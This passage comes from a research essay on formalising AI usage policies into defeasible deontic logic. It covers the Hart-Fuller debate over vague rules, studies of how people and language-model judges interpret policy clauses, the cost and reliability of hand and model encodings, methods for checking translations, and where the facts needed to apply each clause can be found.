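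Fuller (1958) replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* with a case that seems to lie in the core. Some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is clearly a vehicle, but few people would think the rule was meant to keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply even the clearest words without asking what the rule is for.

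A usage policy can face the same problem. Suppose a museum asks Claude to recreate a working 1980s computer worm for display on a machine with no network connection. The worm is malicious code, and the exemption for security research, testing and tool development does not obviously cover an exhibit. The text forbids the request, although it is hard to see what harm the ban would prevent.

If Hart is right, an encoder can write strict rules for the core cases, such as "a car is a vehicle", and leave only the doubtful ones to someone's judgment, whereas if Fuller is right, every rule needs a further condition about its purpose. Alexander Silverman programmed the park rule and found that the system could not handle Fuller's memorial because it could not tell a statue from an ordinary vehicle. An encoder could add "unless it is a monument" only after somebody had thought of monuments. Silverman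 also argued that some concepts become definite only when people apply them to particular cases, and often only with the help of other vague concepts.

*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) reviews the exchange between Hart and Fuller. According to the legal review site Jotwell, Schauer sides with Hart on the main point, that rules often have a core people can apply without considering purposes or consequences, but credits Fuller with seeing that American judges depart from plain meaning in rare cases. This suggests encoding the core of a policy as rules and keeping a way to override them.

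### How people apply the rule

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested how much people rely on a rule's text and how much on its purpose. In one of their four experiments, 200 volunteers judged possible breaches of four rules, including the ban on vehicles in the park and a flat owner's ban on shoes, meant to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes violates the text of the shoe ban but not its purpose, and a guest with muddy bare feet does the reverse. Across the four rules, volunteers saw a breach 62% of the time when only the text was violated and 22% of the time when only the purpose was. Participants with legal training showed the same pattern.

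That supports Hart, but volunteers did not judge by the text alone. In another experiment, they considered a restaurant that had banned dogs after one annoyed the customers. When the dog was quiet and looked like a toy, 90% said its owner broke the rule, compared with 48% when it was a guide dog.

Participants' answers also depended on which questions they were asked. In the last experiment, some of the 364 participants judged both whether the person broke the rule and whether the person was morally to blame. They rated textual breaches as clearer violations than breaches of purpose, at 4.58 against 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Participants who were not asked about blame treated the two kinds of case alike. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that people interpret the question about the rule differently when they can express blame separately. A developer who wants a literal verdict from a reviewer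 might therefore ask about harm in a separate question.

The programmer David Turner turned the park rule into an online game to make a point about content moderation. According to Luu, in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, players disagree even though the game includes instructions for interpreting the rule. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* shows people two possible vehicles at a time instead of asking for yes-or-no answers. It asks questions such as which is the better example, and calculates a score for each vehicle from the choices. A developer could rank reviews from perfunctory to thorough this way, but would still have to decide where on the scale "meaningfully" begins.

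### Terms about purpose

Anthropic forbids identifying anonymous people "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". Other clauses mention techniques used "with the intent of causing emotional harm" and tools "designed to" do something harmful. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and even a person encoding the policy who knew every fact would have to decide what these phrases mean.

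Suppose a woman receives threats from an anonymous account and asks Claude to help identify the sender so that she can go to the police. She wants the threats to stop, but she also knows that the sender may be arrested, which would harm the sender in an obvious sense. The clause applies if "in order to" covers every result she foresees, but not if it covers only her aims. Criminal lawyers distinguish aims from foreseen side effects in the same way, and an encoder would need a separate atom for each.

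The phrase "designed to" leaves unclear whose purpose counts. A program that tries leaked passwords on thousands of websites works the same way for a thief as for a security firm hired by those websites. One person encoding the policy might judge the tool by what it does, and another by what its maker wants it for.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) separates intent from content. Its system gives every conversation two labels per category, one for an attempt to cause or obtain harm and one for harmful material that appears in the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague, the conversation gets the intent label even if the model refuses. If a user innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread and the summary repeats abuse from it, the conversation gets only the content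 label. With a separate atom for each label, an encoder can match each policy clause to what it forbids.

### Measuring interpretive disagreement

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often readers of the same rule disagree, using language models as the readers. They took 56 principles from the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and reworded each as a rule, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." Five open models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) then judged, yes or no, whether chatbot answers complied. The answers came from 5,000 test scenarios drawn from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT.

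They measured disagreement as the entropy of the votes. With p for the share of models that vote yes and q for the share that vote no, the formula is:

```
D  =  − p log₂ p  −  q log₂ q
```

A unanimous panel scores 0, a 4–1 vote scores 0.72, and a 3–2 vote scores 0.97. The researchers average these scores over all scenarios.

On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios tested. Dissent was most frequent, at 94% of scenarios, on a rule that every answer must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". This is probably partly because the rule has no condition limiting when it applies. If someone asks for a cake recipe, one model may fail the answer because it does not mention equality, while another may pass it because equality is irrelevant to the request. Most clauses in a usage policy apply only to a certain kind of conduct, so they should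 cause less of this kind of disagreement.

He and colleagues then tried two remedies. In the first, they kept the rule and told the models how to read it. They wrote twelve instructions based on principles that judges use, such as reading the words narrowly, following the rule's purpose, or assuming that every word adds something. They tested these on all 5,000 scenarios, with the five rules that had divided the panel most. The table gives the average disagreement without an instruction and with the most and least helpful ones.

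| The answer must ... | No instruction | Most helpful | Least helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| be cautious and conservative | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The best instruction for each rule reduced disagreement by a quarter to a third, but no single instruction was best for all five. The instruction to follow a rule's purpose did as well as any other on the rule about assumptions, but slightly increased disagreement on the rule about human control. The instruction to give every word some meaning reduced disagreement on all five rules, by between 11% and 30%, so a developer who wanted a single instruction for a whole policy could start with that one.

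The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. A small model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that produced the least disagreement. In one version they prompted the model with difficult cases, and in another they trained it, rewarding consistent verdicts and, to a lesser extent, staying close to the original text. The best rewrites of five rules cut average disagreement by 72% to 95%, from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10.

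These figures don't show that rewriting works better than instructions. The five rules were different, and a single Qwen model, rather than the panel, judged each answer twelve times, once under each instruction. Five separately trained models might still disagree about the new wording.

Rewriting can also change what a rule requires. The original rule on torture requires an answer to "discourage and oppose" it, while the best rewrite says the answer must not "promote or condone" it. In deontic terms, this replaces an obligation with a prohibition, although most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. A cake recipe satisfies the new rule but arguably violates the old one, so the new rule is easier to apply partly because it requires less. A much worse rewrite, by the prompted model, turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity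 into a requirement that every answer include a "song or rhyme" that promotes safety.

### What agreement among models shows

Low disagreement among models shows that users can expect the same verdict whichever model judges them, which is valuable, but the verdict can still differ from what the rulemaker meant. For example, a panel would always be unanimous on a rule that every answer complies with. He et al. acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent.

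Models may also agree because they learned from similar data. Berlin and Swanda therefore compare models from different companies, and warn that agreement within one family does not show that a text is clear. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) finds that models weigh a rule's text and purpose much as people do, but that one model's repeated answers vary less than those of a comparable group of people. A panel of models could therefore agree on a question that divides the public. Models also sometimes give implausible answers to yes-or-no questions in the research on legal interpretation that *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes, though their readings partly match human judgments.

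Disagreement is more informative, because it means that at least one judge is wrong or the text leaves the question open. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three leading models check 5,000 answers against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. Agreement among the three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed, for example, on whether an answer that deliberately omits some facts breaks the requirement to be factual.

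Even a single model's verdicts can be inconsistent, depending on how many rules it is given at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, presented one at a time and in sets. In one scenario, a chatbot tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57. Almost all such shifts were toward leniency. The verdict on a set contradicted the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

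The separate verdicts are not necessarily correct. Lawyers read a clause in light of the whole document, as the argument from the consent exemption did above. But a lawyer can point to the clause that changed the meaning, whereas here the change happens inside the model. Liao and colleagues had a program revise the rules to reduce disagreement. The two best revisions added explicit priorities and exemptions, and Gemma 4, the only model tested on them, became more consistent. This is some support for stating exceptions formally, even if a model makes the final judgment.

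### What a formaliser can do

One response to an unclear term is to define it narrowly. Berlin and Swanda tested this on harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, replacing one-paragraph definitions with long documents full of rulings on difficult cases. The harassment document has more than 300 lines. It reduced disagreements between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 about harassing intent from 24 to one per thousand ordinary conversations. The largest reduction for any pair of models was 57-fold. Most of the remaining disagreements that the researchers checked involved unclear cases. The models cited different provisions of the same document, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

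Narrow definitions catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones. If "meaningful review" is defined as having the file open for five minutes, a busy reviewer can comply without reading it. Long definitions are hard for people to apply. On non-violent crime, three human annotators with the full document failed to agree in 30.1% of cases, compared with 8.4% for three models. A usage policy is a contract, so its users need to understand it too. Berlin and Swanda keep their definitions private because the definitions describe harmful behaviour in detail, but a developer who did the same would hold customers to rules they could not read.

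An encoder can instead leave the term as an undefined atom, such as `meaningful_review`, and let a person or a model decide whether it is true. The 1986 program did this with "good character". The logic still handles the exceptions and priorities, so the judge has to answer only one narrow question. However, the program can't explain why the atom is true or false, which is often what people dispute. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that a model's answer presents one reading of a term as fact, hiding the other readings and the reasons for choosing between them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes supplementing general principles with human decisions on example cases, drawn from varied contexts and cultures. With a set of decided examples for "meaningfully", a judge could compare a new case with earlier ones, and a user could cite them in an appeal.

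When a clause has several definite readings, the encoder can write them all and compare the verdicts. For the scoring clause, the program could act at once when the user has both notice and consent, or neither, because both readings then give the same result. This works well for grammatical ambiguity, but it misses any reading nobody has thought of. The number of versions of the policy also doubles with each term that has two readings. The program can run them quickly, but somebody has to write and check each reading.

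The encoder can go further and write the arguments for each reading as defeasible rules. Here `ordinary` means that the ordinary reading of the scoring clause is correct:

```
USAGE      ⇒ ordinary      "without A or B" usually means with neither
NO_WASTE   ⇒ ordinary      the strict reading makes "notification" idle
PROTECT    ⇒ ¬ordinary     the strict reading protects more people
```

If nothing ranks these rules, PROTECT blocks the other two and the program adopts neither reading. Ranking USAGE above PROTECT selects the ordinary reading. That puts the text above the purpose, which is close to what Hart and Fuller argued about. A lawyer who disagrees can see exactly which line to change. DDL compares the ranks of rules but doesn't count them, so NO_WASTE adds nothing once USAGE has won. In this respect the model is cruder than legal argument, since a judge would probably find two good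 arguments more persuasive than one.

The remaining option is to refer the question to a person. A program can do this systematically if atoms have a third value, "unsure", as in the study by Liao and colleagues. Under their rule, one clear violation makes the whole verdict a violation. If no rule is clearly violated but the judge is unsure about at least one, the verdict is "unsure" and the case can go to a reviewer. Review takes time and money. A service with a million conversations a day and one doubtful case in a thousand would have 1,000 cases to review daily, or about 83 hours of work at five minutes each. Reviewers also disagree, as in the guide dog example, so they would need a record of earlier decisions to stay consistent.

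Drafters often have good reasons to be vague, though all of these options treat vagueness as a defect. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 60 km/h, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Rules take less effort to apply and let people know in advance what they may do. Struchiner and colleagues add that officials who follow simple rules may make fewer mistakes overall than officials who try to find the best answer in each case. Standards work better in situations the drafter did not foresee, and Hart considered open texture an advantage for this reason. They are also harder to evade, because a dishonest user can see from an exact limit how far it is safe to go. A company that writes a policy for models whose uses it cannot yet imagine has particular reason to include some standards, since nobody could list in advance, for example, every way of being needlessly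 cruel to a model.

He and colleagues accept this trade-off but argue that it depends on the institutions around the text. Courts give reasons, follow precedent and hear appeals, so a vague statute gradually becomes clearer, and someone can correct a bad reading. A vague standard is therefore easier to defend for account closures, where a user can appeal to a person, than for a filter that blocks an answer within a second without giving a reason.

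## Translating policy text into rules

After deciding how to handle a policy's vague terms, an encoder still has to turn each sentence into rules. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) write in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that people used to see this work as a literal translation of law into code, and that newer research treats it more as interpretation. Even a fairly precise clause can require interpretation.

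### One clause, step by step

Suppose a factory lets Claude control a robot arm. Under Anthropic's high-risk rules, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop it, and either the arm or a controller independent of Claude must enforce any limits on its speed or force. One possible encoding is:

```
WATCH      physical_action ⇒O can_watch
STOP       physical_action ⇒O can_stop
LIMIT      physical_action, has_limit ⇒O limit_enforced
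MACHINE    enforced_by_equipment → limit_enforced
SEPARATE   enforced_by_separate_controller → limit_enforced
```

The encoder starts by splitting the text into separate duties. If one rule covered both watching and stopping, the program could report a breach, but not whether the factory lacked a camera or a stop button.

The next step is to choose the atoms. The encoder chose `can_watch` rather than `watches` because the clause only requires that somebody be able to watch. Using `watches` would require the factory to have an employee watching the arm all day.

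The encoder then writes the conditions. LIMIT has the extra condition `has_limit` because the clause is about existing limits and does not seem to oblige a factory to set any.

Each "must" here becomes the operator O. The "or" is harder to translate because a DDL rule has a single atom as its conclusion. The encoder therefore invented the atom `limit_enforced` and wrote two strict rules, one for each way of achieving it.

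The next step is to translate the cross-references. Anthropic lists six kinds of physical action, so the program needs six more rules with the conclusion `physical_action`, spelled exactly that way. If one of them has the conclusion `robot_action` instead, the duties never apply to that kind of action, and the program reports no error.

The last step is to set priorities between conflicting rules. These rules need none because they don't conflict, unlike the insurance waiver and the duty of review.

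Researchers have no settled method for choosing atoms. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, tell coders to keep an adjective with its noun, so "divorced spouse" becomes `divorced_spouse`. Horner and colleagues, who also include Governatori, tell language models to separate the two and write `complaint, urgent` instead of `urgentComplaint`. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but if coders mix them, a rule about `urgent` complaints will not apply to a case recorded as an `urgentComplaint`.

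Coders also tend to leave out what seems obvious to them. Cristani and colleagues give the example of a ban on running in a quiet area. A coder may assume that a person in a wheelchair isn't running, but a program can't use that fact unless someone encodes it.

### What hand encoding costs

Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout. An experiment by Cristani and colleagues points to a similar rate. They taught DDL to 30 people, mostly lawyers, and kept the 14 who passed a trial. Each then encoded seven passages of Italian criminal and private law. Encoding took an average of four seconds per character, or about two hours for a page of 1,800 characters. The fastest rate was just under an hour a page and the slowest almost three hours.

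People who rated themselves as experts in the relevant law were only slightly faster. Test scenarios took as long to encode per character as the law itself, which the researchers had not expected. Correcting small mistakes in the files added roughly a fifth to the time.

At these rates, encoding a ten-page policy with ten pages of test scenarios would take about 48 hours, or six working days. The Italian Criminal Code, at 436,000 characters, would take about 480 hours without tests. Encoding a country's laws by hand is therefore a huge project, but a company with millions of customers could encode its usage policy at little expense, even if it had to redo some clauses after every revision. Cost is probably not what keeps developers from doing it.

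### How far coders disagree

Getting coders to agree is harder. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) had three legally trained research assistants separately encode the same sections of Australia's Copyright Act in a language based on DDL. In the first week, the assistants encoded exceptions to copyright, such as those for research, parody and news reporting. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on a list of atoms. They then separately encoded other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it.

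The researchers measured similarity as the number of items two coders shared, divided by the average number of items the two had written. They calculated it once for the files as submitted and again after tidying them, for example by removing filler words and putting every atom in the present tense.

| | Atoms in common | Rules in common |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, as submitted | 4% | 0% |
| Week 1, tidied | 40% | 17% |
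| Week 2, as submitted | 58% | 1% |
| Week 2, tidied | 85% | 39% |

We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the meeting, because there were three coders and the sections were different each week. Even with a shared vocabulary and tidy names, about three-fifths of the rules still differed.

Some of these differences are harmless, such as writing "If A or B, then C" as one rule or two. Others can change the result when a fact is missing. The Act gives the owner of a literary work an exclusive right to rent out sound recordings of it, unless the work is a computer program. One coder put "not a computer program" among the rule's conditions, while another wrote a separate exception and ranked it above the rule. Witt and colleagues regard both as technically sound, and both give the same answer when the facts include what kind of work it is. When that fact is missing, the version with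 the separate exception grants the right and the other does not.

The coders also disagreed about how to interpret the law. The Act lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use for research or study is fair. Two coders encoded considering these matters as an obligation, and one did not. One coder combined "research or study" into a single atom, although an Australian court had considered the two separately. Coders of a usage policy would have no such rulings to consult, so they might well disagree more.

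People can also accept the same rules but disagree about a case. In one scenario that Cristani and colleagues used, Mario poisons his brother with arsenic after years of abuse. Homicide carries at least 21 years in prison, and poison or premeditation raises the sentence to life. One coder argued that the abuse was a provocation, which probably offset the use of poison but not the premeditation. This kind of weighing is hard to express in a logic that only ranks rules.

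### Translation by language models

Language models can write rules in seconds, so Horner and colleagues tested how good those rules are. DeepSeek-R1 first split Australia's telecommunications code into snippets, breaking up any list of more than two items. For the test, eight models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, translated 22 snippets on handling complaints into DDL. The best prompt contained step-by-step instructions and three worked examples.

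The researchers graded the output with six questions:

1. Do the rules cover everything in the snippet?
2. Is the rule valid in the language, and not redundant?
3. Does it match the meaning of the text?
4. Are the deontic operator and any negations right?
5. Does it have the right conditions?
6. Are the names of its atoms clear, and reused where appropriate?

They asked the first question once per snippet and the others once per rule. A rule that failed one question automatically failed those after it. A snippet's score was the average share of questions 2 to 6 that its rules passed, halved if the rules did not cover everything. A stricter score counted only snippets with no faults.

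The clause on closing complaints shows why the strict score matters. A supplier may close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after complying with clause (c), (d) or (e). With shortened names, one translation was:

```
complaint, consent       ⇒P close
complaint, complied_c    ⇒P close
complaint, complied_d    ⇒P close
complaint, complied_e    ⇒P close
```

These permissions are correct, but the translation lacks the ban they are exceptions to:

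```
complaint ⇒O ¬close
```

In the English text, the word "only" expresses the ban. Without a rule for that ban, nothing forbids a supplier from closing any complaint at any time. The four permissions then have no ban to override, so deleting them would not change what a supplier may do. If the permissions have no other faults, this translation scores 0.5 on the ordinary scale and 0 on the strict one. The score of 0 seems fairer. Anthropic and OpenAI state most of their bans outright, so this mistake should be rarer in a usage policy.

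Horner and colleagues also compared the models' output with an expert encoding of the same sections, which had 69 atoms and 52 rules. Recall is the share of the experts' items that a model produced, and precision is the share of the model's items that matched the experts'. A rule counts as a match only if its conditions and its conclusion both match in meaning.

| Set-up | Atoms: recall | Atoms: precision | Rules: recall | Rules: precision |
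|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one snippet at a time | 84% | 62% | 69% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, one snippet at a time | 81% | 73% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, all snippets in one prompt | 78% | 84% | 56% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, trained on 44 other snippets | 83% | 80% | 69% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 for atoms, then GPT-4o for rules | 71% | 68% | 56% | 66% |

No set-up reproduced more than 69% of the experts' rules. An older system based on hand-written parsing rules had reported 67%, though its developers counted the experts' rules differently. The models made no mistakes with obligation, permission and prohibition in this comparison. The researchers traced most of the errors to the choice of atoms, because when one model chose the atoms and another wrote the rules, changing the second model made little difference.

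The experts used one atom, `resolvable15Days`, wherever the code refers to complaints that a supplier can resolve within 15 days. The models produced `resolveIn15Days`, `resolvedBy15Days` and `cannotResolveIn15Days` for different snippets, and a program treats these as unrelated. Cross-references failed in the same way. The models created an atom for "clause (c) has been complied with", but when they translated clause (c), they wrote no rule that would make this atom true, so the permission that depends on it can never apply. Giving a model the list of atoms it had already used led it to reuse them more often, but frequently in the wrong places.

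Horner and colleagues left out priorities between rules because the sections rarely needed them. The omission matters little in the complaint clause, where an unranked permission still blocks the ban when a customer consents. In OpenAI's policy, the same omission would let the approval of a national security customer cancel the ban on mass domestic surveillance.

The experts' encoding has gaps too. The code requires suppliers to explain their internal procedures to customers who are unhappy with the timeframes and to customers who ask for urgent treatment. The experts encoded only the first group, so some models lost marks for covering both.

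The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025. Current ones would probably do better, particularly at keeping names consistent across a long document, but a better model still can't tell from the text alone which of two reasonable readings the drafters intended.

### A university's policies in first-order logic

In *PolicyKG*, Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026) translated a whole set of policies instead of a few sections. The policies came from the Asian Institute of Technology, a university in Thailand, and covered fees, housing, grievances and other matters in 81 pages. Their program split the text into 1,663 sentences and found 443 rules. Mistral 7B, a small open model, labelled each rule as an obligation, permission or prohibition and wrote a logical formula for it. A fixed template then turned each formula into a check on the university's data.

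They also tested whether first-order logic is enough for such policies. First-order logic can make statements about all things of a certain kind, as in "every student must pay tuition". Higher-order logic can also make statements about all properties, as in "two applicants who share every relevant property must get the same decision", but it is much harder to automate. They searched all 443 rules for six patterns that suggest a need for higher-order logic, and found no rule that needed it. The first author also read the 92 rules for which the model had failed to produce a valid formula, and attributed the failures to long sentences, embedded lists and formatting problems. If these checks missed nothing, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.67% of rules in policies like these need higher-order logic.

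The result is plausible, and most clauses in a usage policy look no more complicated than those in a university's. But the result rests mainly on a pattern search, since nobody checked the other 351 rules by hand for this purpose. It also doesn't settle how to handle exceptions. The formulas use the axioms of standard deontic logic, which produce contradictions once a rule is broken. The program recorded 12 cases where one rule overrides another, but only as notes that another program would have to apply.

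Mistral assigned the right operator to 87% of the rules. Its most common mistake was turning permissions into obligations, which it did with 22 of the 75 permissions. Much of the confusion came from the word "may", which can express either permission or possibility. The human annotators had also misread it and had to correct 12 of their own labels. Three other small models did about as well as Mistral on a sample of 50 sentences.

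On 200 clauses from lease contracts, the average score across categories fell from 0.81 to 0.37, and Mistral recognised almost no permissions. Leases often grant permissions with phrases such as "Tenant shall be entitled to", and the model treated "shall" as a sign of obligation. OpenAI's usage policy could cause a different problem. An entry such as "real money gambling" contains no verb, so a translator has to take the prohibition from the text above the list.

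Kaewsawee and colleagues had more success with names. They gave the model a fixed vocabulary to choose from and corrected near misses automatically. On 15 rules from the EU's data protection law, this raised the number of exact matches with a standard vocabulary from 1 to 11. A developer could write such a vocabulary once for its policy and have both people and models use it, much as the three copyright coders did in their meeting.

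### Unstated assumptions

A translation can get every name right and still add things that are not in the text. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this with non-disclosure agreements in *Know Your Limits*. They gave five models a clause and a statement, and asked whether the statement follows from the clause, contradicts it, or does neither. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 8B.

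One clause allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Strictly, this bars the recipient from using the information for purposes not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the clause doesn't guarantee. Most lawyers would probably infer the ban anyway. When the researchers relabelled 400 examples by the strict standard, 89 that had counted as settled became undecided. Two trained annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement needed an extra assumption.

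The models often supplied such assumptions. One clause required the parties to return materials on request. The model's translation added permissions, further duties to return things, and a provision about which duties continue after the agreement ends, none of which were in the clause. In a usage policy, an invented permission could allow a banned use, and an invented duty could get a customer suspended for breaking a rule that isn't in the policy.

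Wang and colleagues then compared running the formulas through Z3, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together, with asking the model what the result would be. The second method was more accurate for every model, at 83% against 74.5% for Claude. However, the models often answered that a statement followed or was contradicted when Z3, run on the same formulas, found the question undecided. This happened in 15% of cases for GPT-OSS and 53% for Qwen. The researchers call this "scope laundering" because an informal judgment looks like the result of a proof. A developer who wants the reasons for a verdict should therefore run the solver rather than rely on a model's prediction of its output.

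### Denying an "if"

Anthropic's warning that a real-time block "does not by itself indicate a violation" looks like a simple denial of "if a request is blocked, there is a violation". With b for the block and v for the violation, the obvious translation is:

```
¬(b → v)
```

Suppose the warning that a blocked request does not imply a violation is translated as ¬(b → v), where b means that the request was blocked and v means that there was a violation. In classical logic, "if b, then v" is false only when b is true and v is false, so this formula is equivalent to b ∧ ¬v, which means that the request was blocked and there was no violation. Applying it to every request would clear every user of wrongdoing. The warning should not be translated into a rule, because its only purpose is to stop readers from inferring a violation from a block.

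Steffes and Sasdelli tested this kind of sentence in a paper for the NLL2FR workshop. In one of their four dialogues, an attorney asks whether being at the crime scene implies guilt. The judge says no, and the attorney concludes that the client must be innocent. In another, Bob asks whether Eve will be happy if he writes her a poem. Alice says no, because Eve hates poems. She means that if Bob writes the poem, Eve will not be happy, which is a different formula from the judge's "no".

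They gave the dialogues to GPT-5, Llama 3.3 and LogicLinguist, a translation tool built on GPT-4o. With a short prompt, GPT-5 translated two of the four denials correctly, and the other two systems translated one each. A longer prompt with a warning about negated conditionals raised this to three for GPT-5 and LogicLinguist and two for Llama. All three systems failed on the judge's answer with both prompts. The outputs of GPT-5 and LogicLinguist included a comment that the judge had not really committed to the client's innocence, but still gave the formula that implies it.

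Four dialogues are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest a reason to translate directly into DDL. DDL has no way to put "not" in front of a whole rule, so the translator has to decide whether the sentence calls for an opposite rule, a defeater or nothing.

### Checking a translation

The simplest check is for coverage. For each sentence in the policy, the encoder records which rules represent it, or why none do. Kaewsawee and colleagues make this easier by attaching the original sentence to each rule as a comment. A program can also list every atom that a condition uses but no rule concludes and no source of facts supplies. This check would have caught the dead cross-references in the telecommunications code.

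Someone who knows the subject has to compare each rule with its source sentence and check that the rule adds and omits nothing. Witt and colleagues recommend reading the provision in the context of the whole Act, then in light of its purpose, and then returning to the words. To save the reviewer time, Wang and colleagues propose that a solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change an undecided verdict, so that a lawyer only has to accept or reject those assumptions.

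Another method is to translate the rules back into prose and compare the result with the original. Somebody who has not seen the policy should do the translation, or they may fill gaps from memory. The four permissions for closing complaints would come back as sentences such as "a supplier may close a complaint if the customer consents", and a careful reader would notice that "only" was missing. Wang and colleagues report that Amrollahi and others have used a version of this method to detect faulty formalisations. It does not work well for ambiguous phrases, because an encoder who picks the wrong reading of "without notification or their consent" may get the same phrase back.

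Test cases can catch that mistake if the drafters decide the right verdicts, which they should do before they see the rules. In the experiment by Cristani and colleagues, scenarios revealed errors at an average rate of only 6%, but the same group had encoded both the law and the scenarios. The researchers expect a higher rate with separate groups.

The drafters' choice of cases also matters. The table applies three translations of the complaint clause to three cases. One translation has only the permissions, one adds the simple ban and ranks the permissions above it, and one adds a ban that applies only when every exception is known to be absent.

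| What the file shows | Drafters' verdict | Permissions only | Simple ban | Ban with exceptions negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer consented | may close | may close | may close | may close |
| No consent, and no other exception applies | must not close | may close | must not close | must not close |
| Nothing about consent or the other exceptions | must not close | may close | must not close | may close |

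All three translations pass the first test. The second test exposes the missing ban, and only the test with missing facts exposes the badly written one. A good set of tests for a usage policy would therefore include, for each exemption, a case where it applies, one where it doesn't, and one where the facts needed to decide are missing.

### Consistent but wrong

A program can also check whether rules contradict each other. This check is worth doing, but consistent rules can still misstate the text they translate, as the permissions-only translation does. Australia's "robodebt" system, which automatically matched data to find people who had been overpaid welfare, shows how expensive such errors can be. According to Witt and colleagues, legal errors in its code led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of false debts, and a class action over them ended in a settlement worth more than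 A$1.8 billion.

Correct rules can also be useless for the question at hand. In another NLL2FR paper, van Leeuwen, Zbiegień and Steging encoded an article of the Japanese Civil Code on lending things for free. Their rules could determine whether such a loan was effective. But a bar exam question about the same article asked whether the borrower could claim damages under the loan, which the rules could not determine. Several encodings in the earlier sections conclude only whether someone may `proceed`. They would suit a gate that allows or blocks requests, but an auditor who wants to know whom the user should have informed would need other rules.

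Only a court can settle whether an encoding of a statute is right. Australian courts don't give advice in advance, so people who encode statutes there have to make their best guess. An AI developer is better off, because the people who wrote its policy can say what they meant and reword any clause that a test shows to be unclear. They should change the published text as well as the rule, because customers agreed to the text, and if a customer sues over a closed account, the judge will interpret that text rather than the company's code.

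## Establishing the facts

Even a correct rule gives no verdict until somebody decides whether its atoms are true. How well a program can decide this depends mainly on who can know the relevant facts.

### Who knows what

The table groups some conditions from the two current policies by where a program could look to check whether each one is met. A deployer is a company that builds a product on the model, such as the insurer in the earlier examples.

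| Where the fact is | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation or tool results | the user is engaging in an erotic chat | the chatbot claims to hold a professional licence |
| The developer's records | Anthropic authorised the user to train a model on Claude's outputs | OpenAI approved the customer's national security work |
| The deployer | a qualified person reviewed the recommendation | a licensed professional had an appropriate part in the advice |
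| Outside the exchange | the person being tracked consented | the outputs will later train a competing model |

A program can most easily find facts that are in the conversation, but a fact missing from the conversation may still be true. Anthropic lets a deployer disclose that a chatbot is an AI either at the start of each session or in the product interface. A program that reads only the transcript would wrongly report a breach when the notice appears only in a banner above the chat window.

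A developer can settle some conditions entirely from its own records. For example, Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without its prior authorisation, and it can look up whether it gave any. Records are less conclusive about identity, because Anthropic knows which accounts it has banned but has to infer whether a new account belongs to the same person.

Only the deployer can see whether a nurse read a treatment plan before the patient did. For physical equipment, Anthropic also requires the machine to stop or hold a safe state when it loses its connection to Claude. Claude can't observe whether a robot arm does this, because by then the connection is gone.

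Other facts can't be established from the conversation. OpenAI forbids using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse authenticity, but the person depicted isn't there to ask. Users know their own purposes, but the conversation contains only what they choose to say about them. Later use is even harder to establish because the user may not have decided on it yet. OpenAI's ban on training competing models also covers outputs first collected for another reason. A firm could save a model's answers in March to compare products and only decide in June to train on them.

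A single clause can require facts from several sources. Anthropic's ban on training with Claude's outputs depends on a record of authorisation and on what the user does with the outputs afterwards. A program should look up the record first, because if Anthropic authorised the training, the program doesn't need to check whether it took place.

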